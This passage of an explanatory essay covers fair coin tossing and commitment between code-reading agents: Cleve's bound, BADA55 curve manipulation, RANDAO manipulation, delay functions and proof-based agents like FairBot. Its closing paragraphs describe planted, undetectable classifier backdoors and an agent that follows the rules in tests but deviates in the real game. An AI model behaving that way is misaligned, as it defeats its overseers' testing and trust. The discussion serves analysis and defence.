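The proof still holds if honest agents toss coins to decide what to send, because the winning messages work whatever the other side sends. It also covers commitments if one agent has unlimited computing power. For any message it wants to send, such an agent can find private bits that would have led an honest agent to send the same message. In Blum's toss, an Alice with unlimited computing power can factor n and open her commitment either way. Secure tossing therefore depends on some computation being too hard for at least one agent. *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* (Moran, Naor and Segev, 2009) cites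 a more precise result, Impagliazzo and Luby's theorem that any secure coin toss by messages implies the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

Larger groups depend less on secrecy. If n parties openly announce random bits and go with the majority, roughly √n of them can cheat without controlling the result, even with unlimited computing power. Haitner and Karidi-Heller (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip*, proved that no procedure does substantially better against an attacker who chooses the cheaters during the exchange. Two agents lack this protection because one cheater is half the group.

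By the theorem, any procedure must leave somebody in control, but that could be A. Suppose B announces its bit openly, and A then draws a bit from its private source and announces the XOR. A is safe from any designer, however powerful, because B's bit is fixed before A's exists. B would ordinarily be foolish to agree to this, since A could ignore its source and announce green. Here, though, B can read A's code and confirm that A will use whatever bit it draws. The two therefore don't need a seal, which readable code would have ruined if A had no private randomness. B still has to trust the physical source, which it can't inspect by reading a program. B's own bit gives it some protection, because the XOR is still fair if somebody rigged the source in advance without knowing what B would say.

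### Quitting before the end

In all of these exchanges, one party learns the result first. When Bob sends his guess, Alice knows at once whether she has lost the car, and she can hang up without revealing x. In Blum's scheme, the parties sign their messages so that a judge can force a reluctant party to finish. Blum pointed out that the judge must be prepared for either of them to stop, since Bob might also dislike the number he receives and claim that it never arrived.

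Without a judge, if one party quits, the other has to decide what to do. Suppose that B commits in the colour game, A replies with a random bit, and B sees that the result is green and refuses to open its commitment. If A then tosses a new coin and announces the result, B gets purple in half of the games it quits, as well as in the half of all games where the first result was purple. Purple therefore comes up 75% of the time, and the designer averages 1.75.

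Spreading the toss over more rounds reduces what a party can gain by quitting, but Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that it can't eliminate that gain. At any moment, each party has a default bit, which it would output if the other fell silent. Before the first message, these bits are independent, so if they are fair they agree half the time. After the last message they must agree nearly always, so some messages along the way must make the recipient's default bit more likely to match the sender's. The sender knows its own default bit before it sends such a message. It can send the message if it likes the bit and quit if it doesn't, which makes the other party's output lean towards one value.

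For a toss of r rounds, Cleve lists 4r + 1 simple quitters of this kind and calculates their average effect. If honest parties always agree, at least one of the quitters shifts the odds by at least 1/(8r + 2), which is about 1.2 percentage points for 10 rounds and 0.12 for 100. The quitter needs no special computing power and follows the procedure until it stops.

He also described a procedure that limits the damage. B commits to r separate bits. In each round A sends a random bit and B opens one commitment. The XOR of the two bits counts as one vote, and the majority of the r votes decides the toss. If B stops, A fills in the remaining bits at random. By quitting, B can discard only one vote it has already seen, and a single vote rarely decides a majority, so B can shift the odds by on the order of 1/√r. For 100 rounds that is on the order of a tenth, while the lower bound is on the order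 of a hundredth.

This gap stayed open for more than twenty years, until Moran and colleagues found an r-round procedure that a quitter can bias only by an amount of order 1/r. One round is chosen at random, and neither party can recognise it. The parties' default bits are random and unrelated before that round, and both equal the final result from then on. A party that quits before that round has learned nothing about the other's default bit, and one that quits after it can't change that bit. A party can therefore gain only by quitting at exactly that round, and it can do little better than guess which round that is.

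Setting this up takes oblivious transfer, a stronger tool than commitments, in which one party offers two messages and the other receives one of them without revealing which. *Computational Hardness of Optimal Fair Computation* gives evidence that a tool this strong is necessary by showing that procedures that use public-key encryption only as a ready-made component can still be biased by an amount of order 1/√r.

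Recent work gets around Cleve's bound by using time limits. A delay function takes a known minimum time to compute, however many machines work on it. If A and B seal their bits in puzzles that take an hour to solve and must exchange the puzzles within a minute, neither can learn the other's bit before the deadline, and each can solve the other's puzzle later if the other quits. *Fair Multiparty Coin Tossing from Minimal Assumptions* (Ball, Christ and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Bonneau and colleagues that fair tossing among mostly dishonest parties requires delay functions, and aims to show how little else it requires. The agents would need a common clock, however, because somebody simulating A can pause the simulation for an hour while solving A's puzzle.

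### Making the quitter lose

Cleve's theorem guarantees that some quitter can shift the odds, but not that it can shift them towards the colour it wants. Chung, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss*, therefore distinguish two standards. A toss is strongly fair if a cheat can't noticeably change the odds in either direction. It is weakly fair if a cheat can't change them in its own favour, though it may still lower its own chances. Cleve's theorem rules out strong fairness for two parties when one may quit, but Chung and colleagues point out that Blum's original toss was already weakly fair, assuming that one-way functions exist and the cheat's computing power is limited.

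Weak fairness needs only a rule that whoever quits loses. A and B want different colours, so in the colour game the result is green if B fails to open its commitment. If the bits come out purple, B opens and gets 2. If they come out green, B gets 1 whether it opens or quits. The designer's average stays at 1.5 without hundreds of rounds, a secret round or a judge.

Chung and colleagues focused mainly on larger groups, where the members of a coalition may want different things and the two-party rule no longer determines who should lose. Later papers extend their approach. Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences*, let each player assign a different value to each outcome, instead of backing just one, and find procedures under which even a coalition of most of the players has no incentive to cheat. Branco, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretically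 Fair Distributed Coin Tossing With Private Preferences*, let players keep their preferences secret. Honest players get either a fair coin or, if somebody cheats, a coin that leaves the cheaters worse off on average. An authority has to certify each player's preference, because a player who could lie about what it wanted could choose its own penalty. The authority publishes only the totals.

Samin's A doesn't know why B exists, but with two colours it doesn't need to know B's true preference. A can always name green as the penalty for quitting, because green is the best result for A whether or not the designer dislikes it. With three or more colours, A's favourite might also be the designer's second choice, so B could gain by quitting.

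All of these results assume that the coin toss settles the matter. If Alice loses the toss, Bob gets the car without her having to do anything further. In the colour game, the toss only determines what the agents are supposed to play. If B loses, it still has to play green, and the designer can write a B that won't. This B takes part in the toss and opens its commitment if the result is purple, but if the result is green, it quits and plays purple anyway.

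If A keeps to the rule and plays green after B quits, both get 0 in those cases. The designer averages 1, which is less than a fair partner would earn, and A averages 0.5. But A can read B's code and see that B will play purple. If A then plays purple too, to get 1 instead of 0, the outcome is purple every time and the designer averages 2.

Chung and colleagues observe that preventing a coalition from gaining is equivalent to preventing honest players from losing when exactly half the players back each result, because one side's gain is then the other's loss. This holds for a coin toss between A and B as long as both accept the result, since their payoffs always add up to 3. If B can refuse the result, the total can drop to 0, and A can deny the designer a gain only by taking a loss itself. Whether B really loses if it quits then depends on how A responds when B insists on its colour.

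## Taking the bit from outside both agents

A designer can rig a hash of the two agents' programs by rewording B's, and can bias an exchange of sealed choices by making B quit. Both attacks work only because B takes part in producing the bit. In a proposal from the LessWrong discussion that leaves B out, the agents find the simplest description of the question they want to settle, hash it, and use the first bit of the result.

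### Hashing the question

Both agents would hash something like "sky colour, green or purple", again with 0 for green and 1 for purple. Neither program's text goes into the hash, so A plays the same colour whatever B's program is.

If the bit is purple, an honest partner gets 2, and so does the designer. If it is green, an honest partner gets 1, and the designer can't get more than that. For any given question, then, clever design gains nothing over honesty. (A's payoff floor is still 0.)

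But A has become a rock itself. Anyone can find its colour by computing the hash. Hashing the two programs would have given purple to about half of A's honest partners, but hashing the question gives it to all of them or none. The procedure is fair only across questions, since about 500 of 1,000 unrelated disputes would go each way. Two makers who adopted the rule before knowing which disputes would arise could each expect 1.5, but someone who has already computed the hash for this dispute knows whether they will get 2 or 1.

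The designer can exploit that without changing the bit, by computing the hashes for 1,000 possible disputes and building a B only for the 500 or so that come out purple. A then follows its rule and gets 1 every time. Samin's A doesn't know why B exists, so it can't rule this out.

### Choosing the description, the language and the hash

"Hash the simplest description" also leaves the agents to agree on a wording, a language to write it in, a hash function, which bit to read and which colour 0 means. Even if everything else is settled, whoever assigns the colours to 0 and 1 after seeing the hash can pick the result.

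Asking for the simplest description still leaves some choice of wording. The usual formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text. This length depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it only by a limited amount, but descriptions of a sky colour are so short that this may be enough to change which one counts as simplest. Also, no algorithm finds the shortest program in every case, so the agents have to stop searching at some point and use the best they have found. A designer who has searched for longer may know a simpler description, and can keep it secret unless its hash gives purple.

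A designer who starts work after A is finished can't use this freedom, because A's code already contains the wording, the hash function and the labels. The advantage now belongs to whoever acts early enough to influence which procedure A's maker considers obvious. A's own maker can also abuse the freedom by trying two hash functions, keeping the one that gives green, and defending the choice on its merits. B's maker would then be dealing with a green rock whose hash function has a plausible justification. Reading A's code wouldn't reveal this, just as reading B's code doesn't reveal a search.

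The natural defence is to allow only choices that nobody could find suspicious. Cryptographers have tried this, and one study examines how much it restricts a cheat.

### A million natural procedures

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on an elliptic curve, an equation whose coefficients a standards body publishes for everyone to use. If the body secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, it could search for such a curve and make it the standard. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) wrote a satirical manual for such a body, *How to manipulate curve standards*, and ran the searches themselves. They had no secret weakness to plant, so they searched instead for curves with a visible mark, a coefficient that contains the string BADA55 when written in hexadecimal.

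One safeguard is to publish a seed along with the curve and derive the coefficient by hashing the seed. Some standards call the resulting curves "verifiably random". Bernstein and colleagues tried seeds until they found a secure curve whose coefficient began with BADA55EC, as about one hash in 4.3 billion does. A 256-bit curve took them less than seven hours on 41 graphics cards. The group, which calls itself the BADA55 Research Team, points out on its website that people who check such a curve verify only a hash computation, and that the check would succeed even if the seed had not been chosen at random. A has the same difficulty when it inspects B.

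A stricter safeguard replaces the seed with a familiar constant, such as π or e, which cryptographers call a nothing-up-my-sleeve number. Brainpool, a German consortium, derived its curves from e. Bernstein and colleagues listed the choices that such a procedure still leaves open and tried several innocent-looking options for each:

| Choice | Options tried |
|---|---|
| Constant (17, such as π, √2 and cos(1), plus reciprocals) | almost 34 |
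| Way of extracting bits from the constant | about 3 |
| Hash function | 10 |
| Size and position of a counter | 9 |
| Length of the hash input | 6 |
| Byte order | 2 |
| Way of deriving one coefficient's seed from the other's | 8 |

Multiplied together, these come to about a million (2²⁰) procedures, which the group's computers went through in a few hours. A given coefficient has about a 1 in 131,000 (2¹⁷) chance of containing the string BADA55, so quite a few of the procedures produced it. One of these starts from cos(1) and uses a recent, highly regarded hash function. The BADA55 Research Team's *BADA55 Crypto* satirically presents the resulting curve as a fix for the problems with Brainpool's.

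A sceptic might suspect the group of finding an amusing string first and claiming afterwards to have looked for it. To answer this, they published a second curve, derived from e, that contains the same string. Perrin (2014), in *BADA55 elliptic curves*, objected that an early version of the work was wrong to claim a one-in-a-million property. The string didn't have to come at the start of the coefficient, so the probability was closer to 1 in 2¹⁷. The 2015 paper gives that figure for the string.

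Some cryptographers proposed something similar to hashing the simplest description, but without the hash. They wanted to take the smallest coefficient that passes the security tests. Bernstein and colleagues found that plausible variations on a Microsoft proposal of this type still gave hundreds of thousands of curves.

The estimate of a million natural-looking procedures may be too high, because the researchers judged for themselves what the public would accept, extrapolating from constants in earlier standards, and didn't survey anyone. But even if only one in 10,000 of those procedures really looked natural, about 100 would remain, and a designer who wants one particular colour needs to try only two on average.

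### Public randomness beacons

Lottery numbers, unlike cos(1), cannot be computed in advance. CryptoExperts' *Million Dollar Curve* takes its randomness from national lottery draws held around the world in February 2016, so that nobody, including its makers, could plant a trap in the curve. The makers had to decide how to combine the draws before seeing them, because otherwise they would have had the same kind of freedom as with cos(1).

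Samin's agents have no such draw to wait for, so using one relaxes the puzzle. A randomness beacon is a convenient source because it publishes fresh random values at regular intervals. *Randomness beacons in theory and practice* (Bonneau, 2025) says that attackers should be unable to predict, manipulate or block the values. If A and B agree today to use the first bit of tomorrow's noon value, each averages 1.5. If A follows the bit whatever B does, A also has the no-gain guarantee, as it did with a hash of the two programs when neither maker had seen the other's program.

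A beacon called drand publishes 256 bits every 30 seconds and has 20 nodes, run by universities and companies. The nodes hold shares of a single signing key, and any 11 of them can sign the number of the current round. Each round has only one valid signature, so the nodes can't pick among several results. But 11 colluding nodes could work out every future value. A designer with access to those values could again build B only for disputes that B will win, and Bonneau notes that attacks on beacons are invisible.

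### Withholding the last contribution

Other beacons combine contributions from many parties, and the last party can work out the result before deciding whether to contribute. Bonneau describes beacon designs in general as patches for this problem.

Ethereum, a large blockchain, has a beacon of this kind called RANDAO. *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (Alpturer and Weinberg, 2024) explains how it works. Ethereum divides time into epochs of 32 slots, and each slot lasts 12 seconds. In each slot, one participant may add a block to the chain and collect a reward. The block includes the participant's signature on the epoch number, and the network hashes that signature and XORs the hash into a running value. The value at the end of an epoch determines who gets the slots two epochs later. A participant's chance of getting a slot is proportional to its stake, the money it has deposited.

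A participant has only one valid signature per epoch, so it can't search through alternatives. It can, however, skip its slot, which leaves the running value unchanged. Somebody who controls the last k slots can publish or skip each of them, and so choose among 2ᵏ final values. Suppose the agents read their colour from RANDAO and the designer controls the last slots:

| Last slots controlled | Values to choose from | Chance of purple | Designer's average, before lost rewards |
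|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 75% | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 93.8% | 1.94 |
| 3 | 8 | 99.6% | 2.00 |

The designer usually won't have those slots. With 10% of the stake, it controls the last slot in one epoch out of ten and the last two in one out of a hundred. Averaged over all epochs, the chance of purple rises only from 50% to about 52.7%.

*Selfish Mixing and RANDAO Manipulation* documents an unusually large opportunity for manipulation. In epoch 184,869, validators belonging to Lido, a staking service, held all of the last eight slots, so they could have chosen among 2⁸ = 256 possible values by publishing or skipping in each slot. They published in all eight and received seven slots two epochs later. Replaying the alternatives showed that skipping four particular slots would have brought them 16, or 12 after subtracting the four skipped. This would have been hard to arrange, because about 30 independent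 operators run Lido's validators.

Such large gains are rare. Coinbase, the next largest holder at the time, could have gained seven slots in the first week of July 2023, on top of the about 3,528 it expected. Alpturer and Weinberg calculated that, with the best possible strategy, a participant with 10% of the stake can get 10.19% of the slots, and one with 20% can get 20.68%.

These small figures are less reassuring for the colour game, because they assume that a manipulator only wants more slots. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, allow for other rewards. Manipulation becomes more attractive if part of a skipped block's reward passes to the next block, or if consecutive blocks are worth more than the same number of separate ones. They also show that large enough penalties for skipping the last slots can make honest behaviour optimal again.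 But a penalty that deters someone who wants extra slots may be too small to deter a designer who wants a purple sky. It would have to outweigh how much more the designer values purple than green, and Bonneau points out that an attacker's possible gains are hard to bound when a beacon serves several purposes.

The designer doesn't need its own stake either. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents a contract through which whoever holds the last k slots can auction the choice among the 2ᵏ values. The seller reveals its k contributions, buyers bid on the outcomes they want, and the seller has an incentive to produce the outcome with the highest total bid. A's maker could bid for green, but someone who wanted the other colour could outbid it.

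One reply to *Selfish Mixing and RANDAO Manipulation* suggested closing entries to a lottery well before the draw, for instance 16 epochs ahead, so that no entrant could expect to hold the right slots at the right moment. This helps against a designer who relies on luck, but less against a large group that plans ahead. *RANDAO target slot attack analysis* claims that colluding holders of 33% of the validators could secure one chosen slot with 99.5% success, by using each manipulation to keep favourable slots for the next.

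### Delay functions

Withholding works because the last contributor can compute the result before its turn ends. The delay functions mentioned earlier can prevent this, because extra machines don't speed them up. One example is repeated squaring. Start with 2, square it, keep the remainder after division by 77, and repeat. This gives 4, 16, 25 and 9. Each step needs the result of the step before, so a second machine can't start halfway through. (Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut, so real systems use numbers that nobody can factor, or other structures with no known shortcut.)

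In the simplest beacon of this kind, everybody publishes a contribution openly, and the beacon's value is the output of a delay function applied to all of them. Suppose the function takes an hour to compute. The participant with the last slot has 12 seconds to decide whether to publish. It can use two machines to compute the values with and without its contribution, but both will finish almost an hour after the deadline.

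The protection here depends largely on the 12-second deadline. If A and B put the hash of their two programs through the same function and the designer has no deadline, the function is only another slow hash, and the designer can still test several versions of B at once on separate machines.

To stop this search, A has to ensure that the designer can't start computing early or change B late. For example, a beacon could publish a fresh number at noon, and the designer would have to post a hash of B's finished code on a public record by 12:01. The bit would be the output of the one-hour function applied to the beacon's number and both programs. The designer would then have one minute after seeing the number to choose a version of B, but would need an hour to find out which bit any version produces. Bonneau warns that someone with faster hardware may learn the result early, so the deadline needs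 a safety margin. If the designer's machines are ten times faster than expected, the designer has the answer after six minutes, which is too late for a 12:01 deadline but early enough for a 12:10 one.

The designer could still post hashes of 20 versions of B before the deadline, wait an hour, and send one that comes out purple. A can prevent this by calculating the bit from the beacon's number alone, without using either program, so that all 20 versions get the same bit. The procedure must also be final by the deadline. If A would accept either of two beacons, a designer who sees both values before finishing B can write a B that favours the purple one, and at least one of the two is purple 75% of the time.

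So the bit must not depend on B, and nobody may know it until both the procedure and B are final. Hashing the question gives a bit that doesn't depend on B, but the designer can compute it years in advance. A beacon also fails the second requirement in Samin's example of acausal trade, because a designer who simulates A's surroundings can read tomorrow's noon value before writing B.

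## Programs that act on proofs about each other

A beacon can give the agents a fair random bit, but B still has to act on it. Since A can read B's code, A could adopt the policy of following the bit only if it can prove that B will too. But B may be waiting for the same proof about A, and it isn't obvious that either would ever find one. Researchers first solved this problem for the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

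### FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which reads its opponent's code and searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. These axioms can also express facts about programs, because one can write any program as a number.

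FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it finds a proof that the program will cooperate. It defects against a program that always defects, because no such proof exists (assuming that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements). Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although each one's search seems to depend on the other's succeeding first, so one would expect both to fail. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try to predict this outcome, himself included, got it wrong at first.

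The reason is Löb's theorem. Löb showed in 1955 that Peano arithmetic can prove a claim of the form "if S is provable, then S is true" only when it can also prove S itself, even though such a claim looks harmless for any statement S. In Critch's example, if Peano arithmetic could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", it could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

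Let p be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and q the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. If p is provable, then q is true, because the second FairBot will find the proof and cooperate. In the same way, if q is provable, then p is true.
2. Anyone who can prove "p and q" can prove p and can prove q.
3. So if "p and q" is provable, then "p and q" is true.
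4. Peano arithmetic can establish all of this from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "p and q".

Both searches succeed, and each FairBot gets 2.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) explain the idea for programs like these in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. Let L be the sentence "If L is provable, then both programs cooperate." Suppose L is provable. Then the programs can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof. Together with L, this gives them a proof that both will cooperate, so they cooperate. This shows that if L is provable, both programs cooperate. But that is L, so we have proved L. L is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate.

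Nothing in this argument compares the two texts. Unlike copies of Tennenholtz's program, two FairBots cooperate even if their authors used different programming languages.

### Proofs of limited length

Nobody could run FairBot as described, because it may have to search through infinitely many proofs. Critch's version checks only proofs of up to k characters. Critch and colleagues point out that even in an easy case, such as proving that a given program always defects, 10 characters are too few, but a billion, or about 200,000 pages, should be plenty.

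A limit could also break the argument for two FairBots, since checking a proof takes extra steps and makes the argument longer. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that allows for this. Roughly, the argument has to mention the limit, k, but large numbers don't take many characters to write (a trillion has only 13 digits). The argument's length therefore grows much more slowly than k, and it fits within the limit once k is large enough. Two limited FairBots then cooperate, as do any two different programs that each cooperate on finding a short enough proof that the other will.

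Searching every possible text in alphabetical order would still take impossibly long. But the search order doesn't affect the result, and Critch and colleagues note that programs that try the known proof first could finish in a fraction of a second.

The limited FairBot is also called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its counterpart, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems friendlier because it cooperates by default. The argument above also works with "defect" in place of "cooperate", so the two programs prove that they will both defect.

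Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in either program produces the other, which suggests but doesn't prove that they must make opposite moves. If they do, DupocBot must defect while CupodBot cooperates, because DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. The argument is incomplete because swapping the moves in the programs doesn't swap them inside the system that checks the proofs.

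Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by building a proof system that treats the two moves alike. It represents the moves by two symbols and adds only one axiom, that one symbol equals 0 and the other equals 1, without fixing which is which. Swapping the symbols turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs' searches succeed or fail together. In this system, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates whatever the limit is, and their payoffs are 3 and 0 respectively.

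Duclaux and colleagues wrote the whole theory in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The work took about two months and came to about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents. They also used Löb's theorem to correct a mistake in the earlier work. Critch and colleagues had described a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. As an easy exercise, they asked readers to show that this program cooperates with one that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit on its proof search, it defects against everybody. If the program is going to defect, then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true simply because the program won't cooperate, so the prediction that it will defect is self-fulfilling.

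### What "unexploitable" means

Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates. FairBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate. A program that always defects is also unexploitable, so the property is useful only in a program that also cooperates with others.

The definition rules out a single outcome and doesn't otherwise require a program to do well. FairBot gets 2 from a program that always cooperates, when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. They compare such an opponent to a cold virus that happens not to make you sicker, and few people would feel they owed the virus anything for that.

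An improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against a program that always cooperates.

PrudentBot needs stronger axioms for the second proof. FairBot defects against a defector because its search for a proof fails, and Peano arithmetic can't prove that a search for a proof in Peano arithmetic will fail. That would amount to proving that Peano arithmetic is consistent (free of contradictions), which Gödel showed it can't do. PrudentBot therefore adds the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. A program with a limit on proof length can't use this solution. According to Duclaux and colleagues, whether a limited PrudentBot cooperates with a copy of itself depends on an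 open question about how long certain proofs have to be.

### No program is best against everybody

Barasz and colleagues show that no program does at least as well as every other program against every opponent. For any program X, somebody can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. Against this opponent, X gets at most 1, while a different program that defects gets 3.

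This opponent has to recognise X's text, but TrollBot, a less contrived opponent, responds only to behaviour. TrollBot cooperates with a program if it can prove that the program would cooperate with an unconditional defector. FairBot wouldn't, so it and TrollBot defect against each other and get 1 each. A program that always cooperates gets 2 against TrollBot, but it gets 0 against the unconditional defector, while FairBot gets 1.

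Barasz and colleagues don't expect to meet a TrollBot that arose naturally. The same assumption isn't safe for Samin's A, because a designer may have written B with A's code at hand. In the colour game, the designer could write a B that plays purple with A and green with every other program. A then gets at most 1, while another program could get 2. This doesn't rule out the no-gain guarantee, which limits what the designer can earn but doesn't require A to do as well as every other program would against the same B.

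### Proving that B will follow the lottery

Suppose both agents will see a fair bit that nobody can influence, with 0 for green and 1 for purple. A searches for a proof that B will play the bit's colour, whichever value the bit takes. If A finds one, it follows the bit. Otherwise, it uses private randomness to play green with probability 1/3. B does the same, but its fallback is to play purple with probability 1/3. The argument for two FairBots applies with "follow the bit" in place of "cooperate", so both follow the bit and each averages 1.5.

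If B always plays purple, or backs out when the bit is green, no such proof exists and A uses its fallback. The designer then averages at most 4/3, so the no-gain guarantee holds. A's floor is 2/3. An A that followed the bit without any proof would also have the no-gain guarantee, but a hostile B could read the bit and play the other colour every time, leaving A with 0. Requiring a proof therefore protects A from harm, and B's text doesn't have to match A's.

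Proving how another agent will act doesn't make a shared random bit fair. If agents A and B choose a colour using a bit from a hash of their two programs, A may correctly prove that B will play the colour the hash gives, but the proof is just as valid if B's designer searched for a program that makes the hash give purple.

FairBot's other strength, that it never cooperates with a defector, doesn't carry over either. Compare A's options against an opponent whose move A can't change:

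| Opponent | A's move | A gets | Opponent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | Cooperate | 0 | 3 |
| Always defects | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Always plays purple | Purple | 1 | 2 |
| Always plays purple | Green | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a defector is better for A and worse for the opponent, so a single rule both protects A and denies the opponent a reward. In the colour game, however, A's best reply to a purple rock is to match it, which is what the rock's designer wants. A would have to match every rock if it could never accept its worst payoff, and would get nothing if it could never reward a rock. The one-in-three fallback is a compromise that gives A 2/3 and the rock 4/3.

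### Why proofs can't choose the colour

It is difficult for the agents to settle on a colour by proof alone, without the outside bit. The symmetry that Duclaux and colleagues used for DupocBot and CupodBot shows why. Suppose A plays green unless it can prove that B will play purple, and B, its mirror image, plays purple unless it can prove that A will play green.

If A's search succeeded, swapping the colours in its proof would give B the proof it was looking for. A would then play purple and B would play green, but A would have proved that B plays purple, which would be false. Both searches therefore fail, so A plays green, B plays purple, and both get 0.

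In their proof system, any program and its mirror image make opposite moves. Two agents that are equally attached to their own colours and equally willing to compromise can therefore mismatch every time. They need something that treats the two colours differently. Even a public bit doesn't help A coordinate with its exact mirror image, which would read 0 as purple where A reads it as green. The agents need a shared convention about what the bit means before they can prove that they will both follow it.

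Proofs about probabilities don't remove this need. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that cooperates with probability 0.9 once it has proved that its opponent will cooperate with at least that probability. Two copies playing each other both cooperate at least 80% of the time. In the colour game, A could similarly prove that B tosses its own fair coin, but with separate coins they would still mismatch half the time.

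### Bargaining by proof

Barasz and colleagues listed games with several reasonable agreements as an open problem. Programs like FairBot can enforce an agreement, but they don't settle which one to make. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* explains that the prisoner's dilemma is easier because FairBot paired with PrudentBot is a strong Nash equilibrium, meaning that the two players couldn't both do better even if they switched programs together. In the colour game, both playing green and both playing purple already have this property, so it doesn't help the players choose between them.

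Later proposals extend FairBot to bargaining. The programs are often called modal bargaining agents, after modal logic, which describes what they can prove. Such an agent goes through a list of possible agreements. At each step, it searches for a proof that if it does its part, the other agent will too, and it acts on the first agreement for which it finds one. Each step uses slightly stronger axioms than the last, so the agent can take into account that earlier searches failed. If both agents consider the same agreement at the same step, the circular argument from FairBot applies and they reach that agreement.

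They therefore need to put their lists in the same order in advance. Whoever chooses that order decides which of them gets 2, since A always does if both lists put green first, and B does if both put purple first.

In one version, the agents needn't agree on what is fair. Each starts from the payoffs it considers fair and gradually lowers its demands, and each ends up with the smaller of the two amounts proposed for it. Suppose A considers 1.5 each fair, while the designer has built B to hold out for 2, with 1 for A. They settle on 1 for A and 1.5 for B. With shared randomness, they can produce these averages by playing green one time in six, purple four times in six, and deliberately mismatching the remaining one time in six. The designer gains nothing by making B demand more, although A loses 0.5. The agents must still share a source of randomness, a way of measuring payoffs and a schedule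 for lowering their demands.

Another version lets each agent write its own list at random, favouring the agreements it likes. In the colour game, suppose A writes green at 90% of the steps and B writes purple at 90% of them. At any given step, they both have green 9% of the time and both have purple 9% of the time, so the first match is equally likely to be either colour. The chance that they go 50 steps without a match is about 1 in 20,000. (The programs also need a technical device to tell apart the same colour at different steps.)

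This is a fair lottery between two honest agents, and neither needs to know the other's list in advance. But A's list is part of its code, so a designer who has read it can give B a list with purple at every step, which makes the first match always purple. If A required B's list to contain some green, the designer could put the green after the first match.

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* describes the results on programs like FairBot as very limited in scope, partly because each program's behaviour is crafted for a specific game instead of derived from general rules of reasoning. The bargaining versions have the same weakness, because someone has to give A and B matching lists or schedules before they can prove anything useful about each other.

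### What A can't learn from the code

A must also be able to find the proofs. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible B, whether B will follow the lottery. B might first run some other computation and follow the lottery only if that computation finishes, and no general method can tell whether a computation will finish.

This doesn't make A less safe, because A can use its fallback against any B it can't verify. But honest partners with complicated code lose out. Critch and colleagues see this as partly an advantage, since programs like DupocBot reward opponents that are easy to understand rather than those made of "spaghetti code". However, a designer who has rigged the bit wants A to follow it, and so has a strong reason to make B easy to read. An honest agent in Samin's acausal trade may have been built by someone who never thought about making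 it readable to A.

Even a short program can be hard to verify if its behaviour depends on a search that fails. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a program that cooperates with everyone except an exact copy of CupodBot. The program searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, and cooperates if it finds none. It therefore cooperates with DupocBot, but DupocBot can only find this out by proving that the search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within DupocBot's limit.

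A true statement about what a program will do may have no proof short enough for the program to find. Suppose a program searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof would be wrong. So the search fails and the program defects, but any proof that it defects must be longer than k characters.

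A has to prove how B will act towards A itself, because B's designer can exploit a check on how B treats some standard partner. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with any program that it can prove would cooperate with FairBot. An opponent can recognise FairBot's exact text, cooperate with it, and defect against everyone else, including JustBot.

If B is a neural network, reading it may reveal very little. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that lets them get any answer they want by slightly altering the input. Someone who can only run the classifier can't feasibly find an input that reveals the backdoor. For some training methods, even someone who can see the whole network can't tell that it has one.

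A rare trigger helps the designer little if the bit comes from a beacon that nobody can influence. A could run B on 1,000 random beacon values. If B ignored the bit on 0.3% of values, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing, and the designer can't choose which value comes up in the real game. The test fails if B can tell it apart from the real game, because B can then follow the bit in every test and play purple in the real game.

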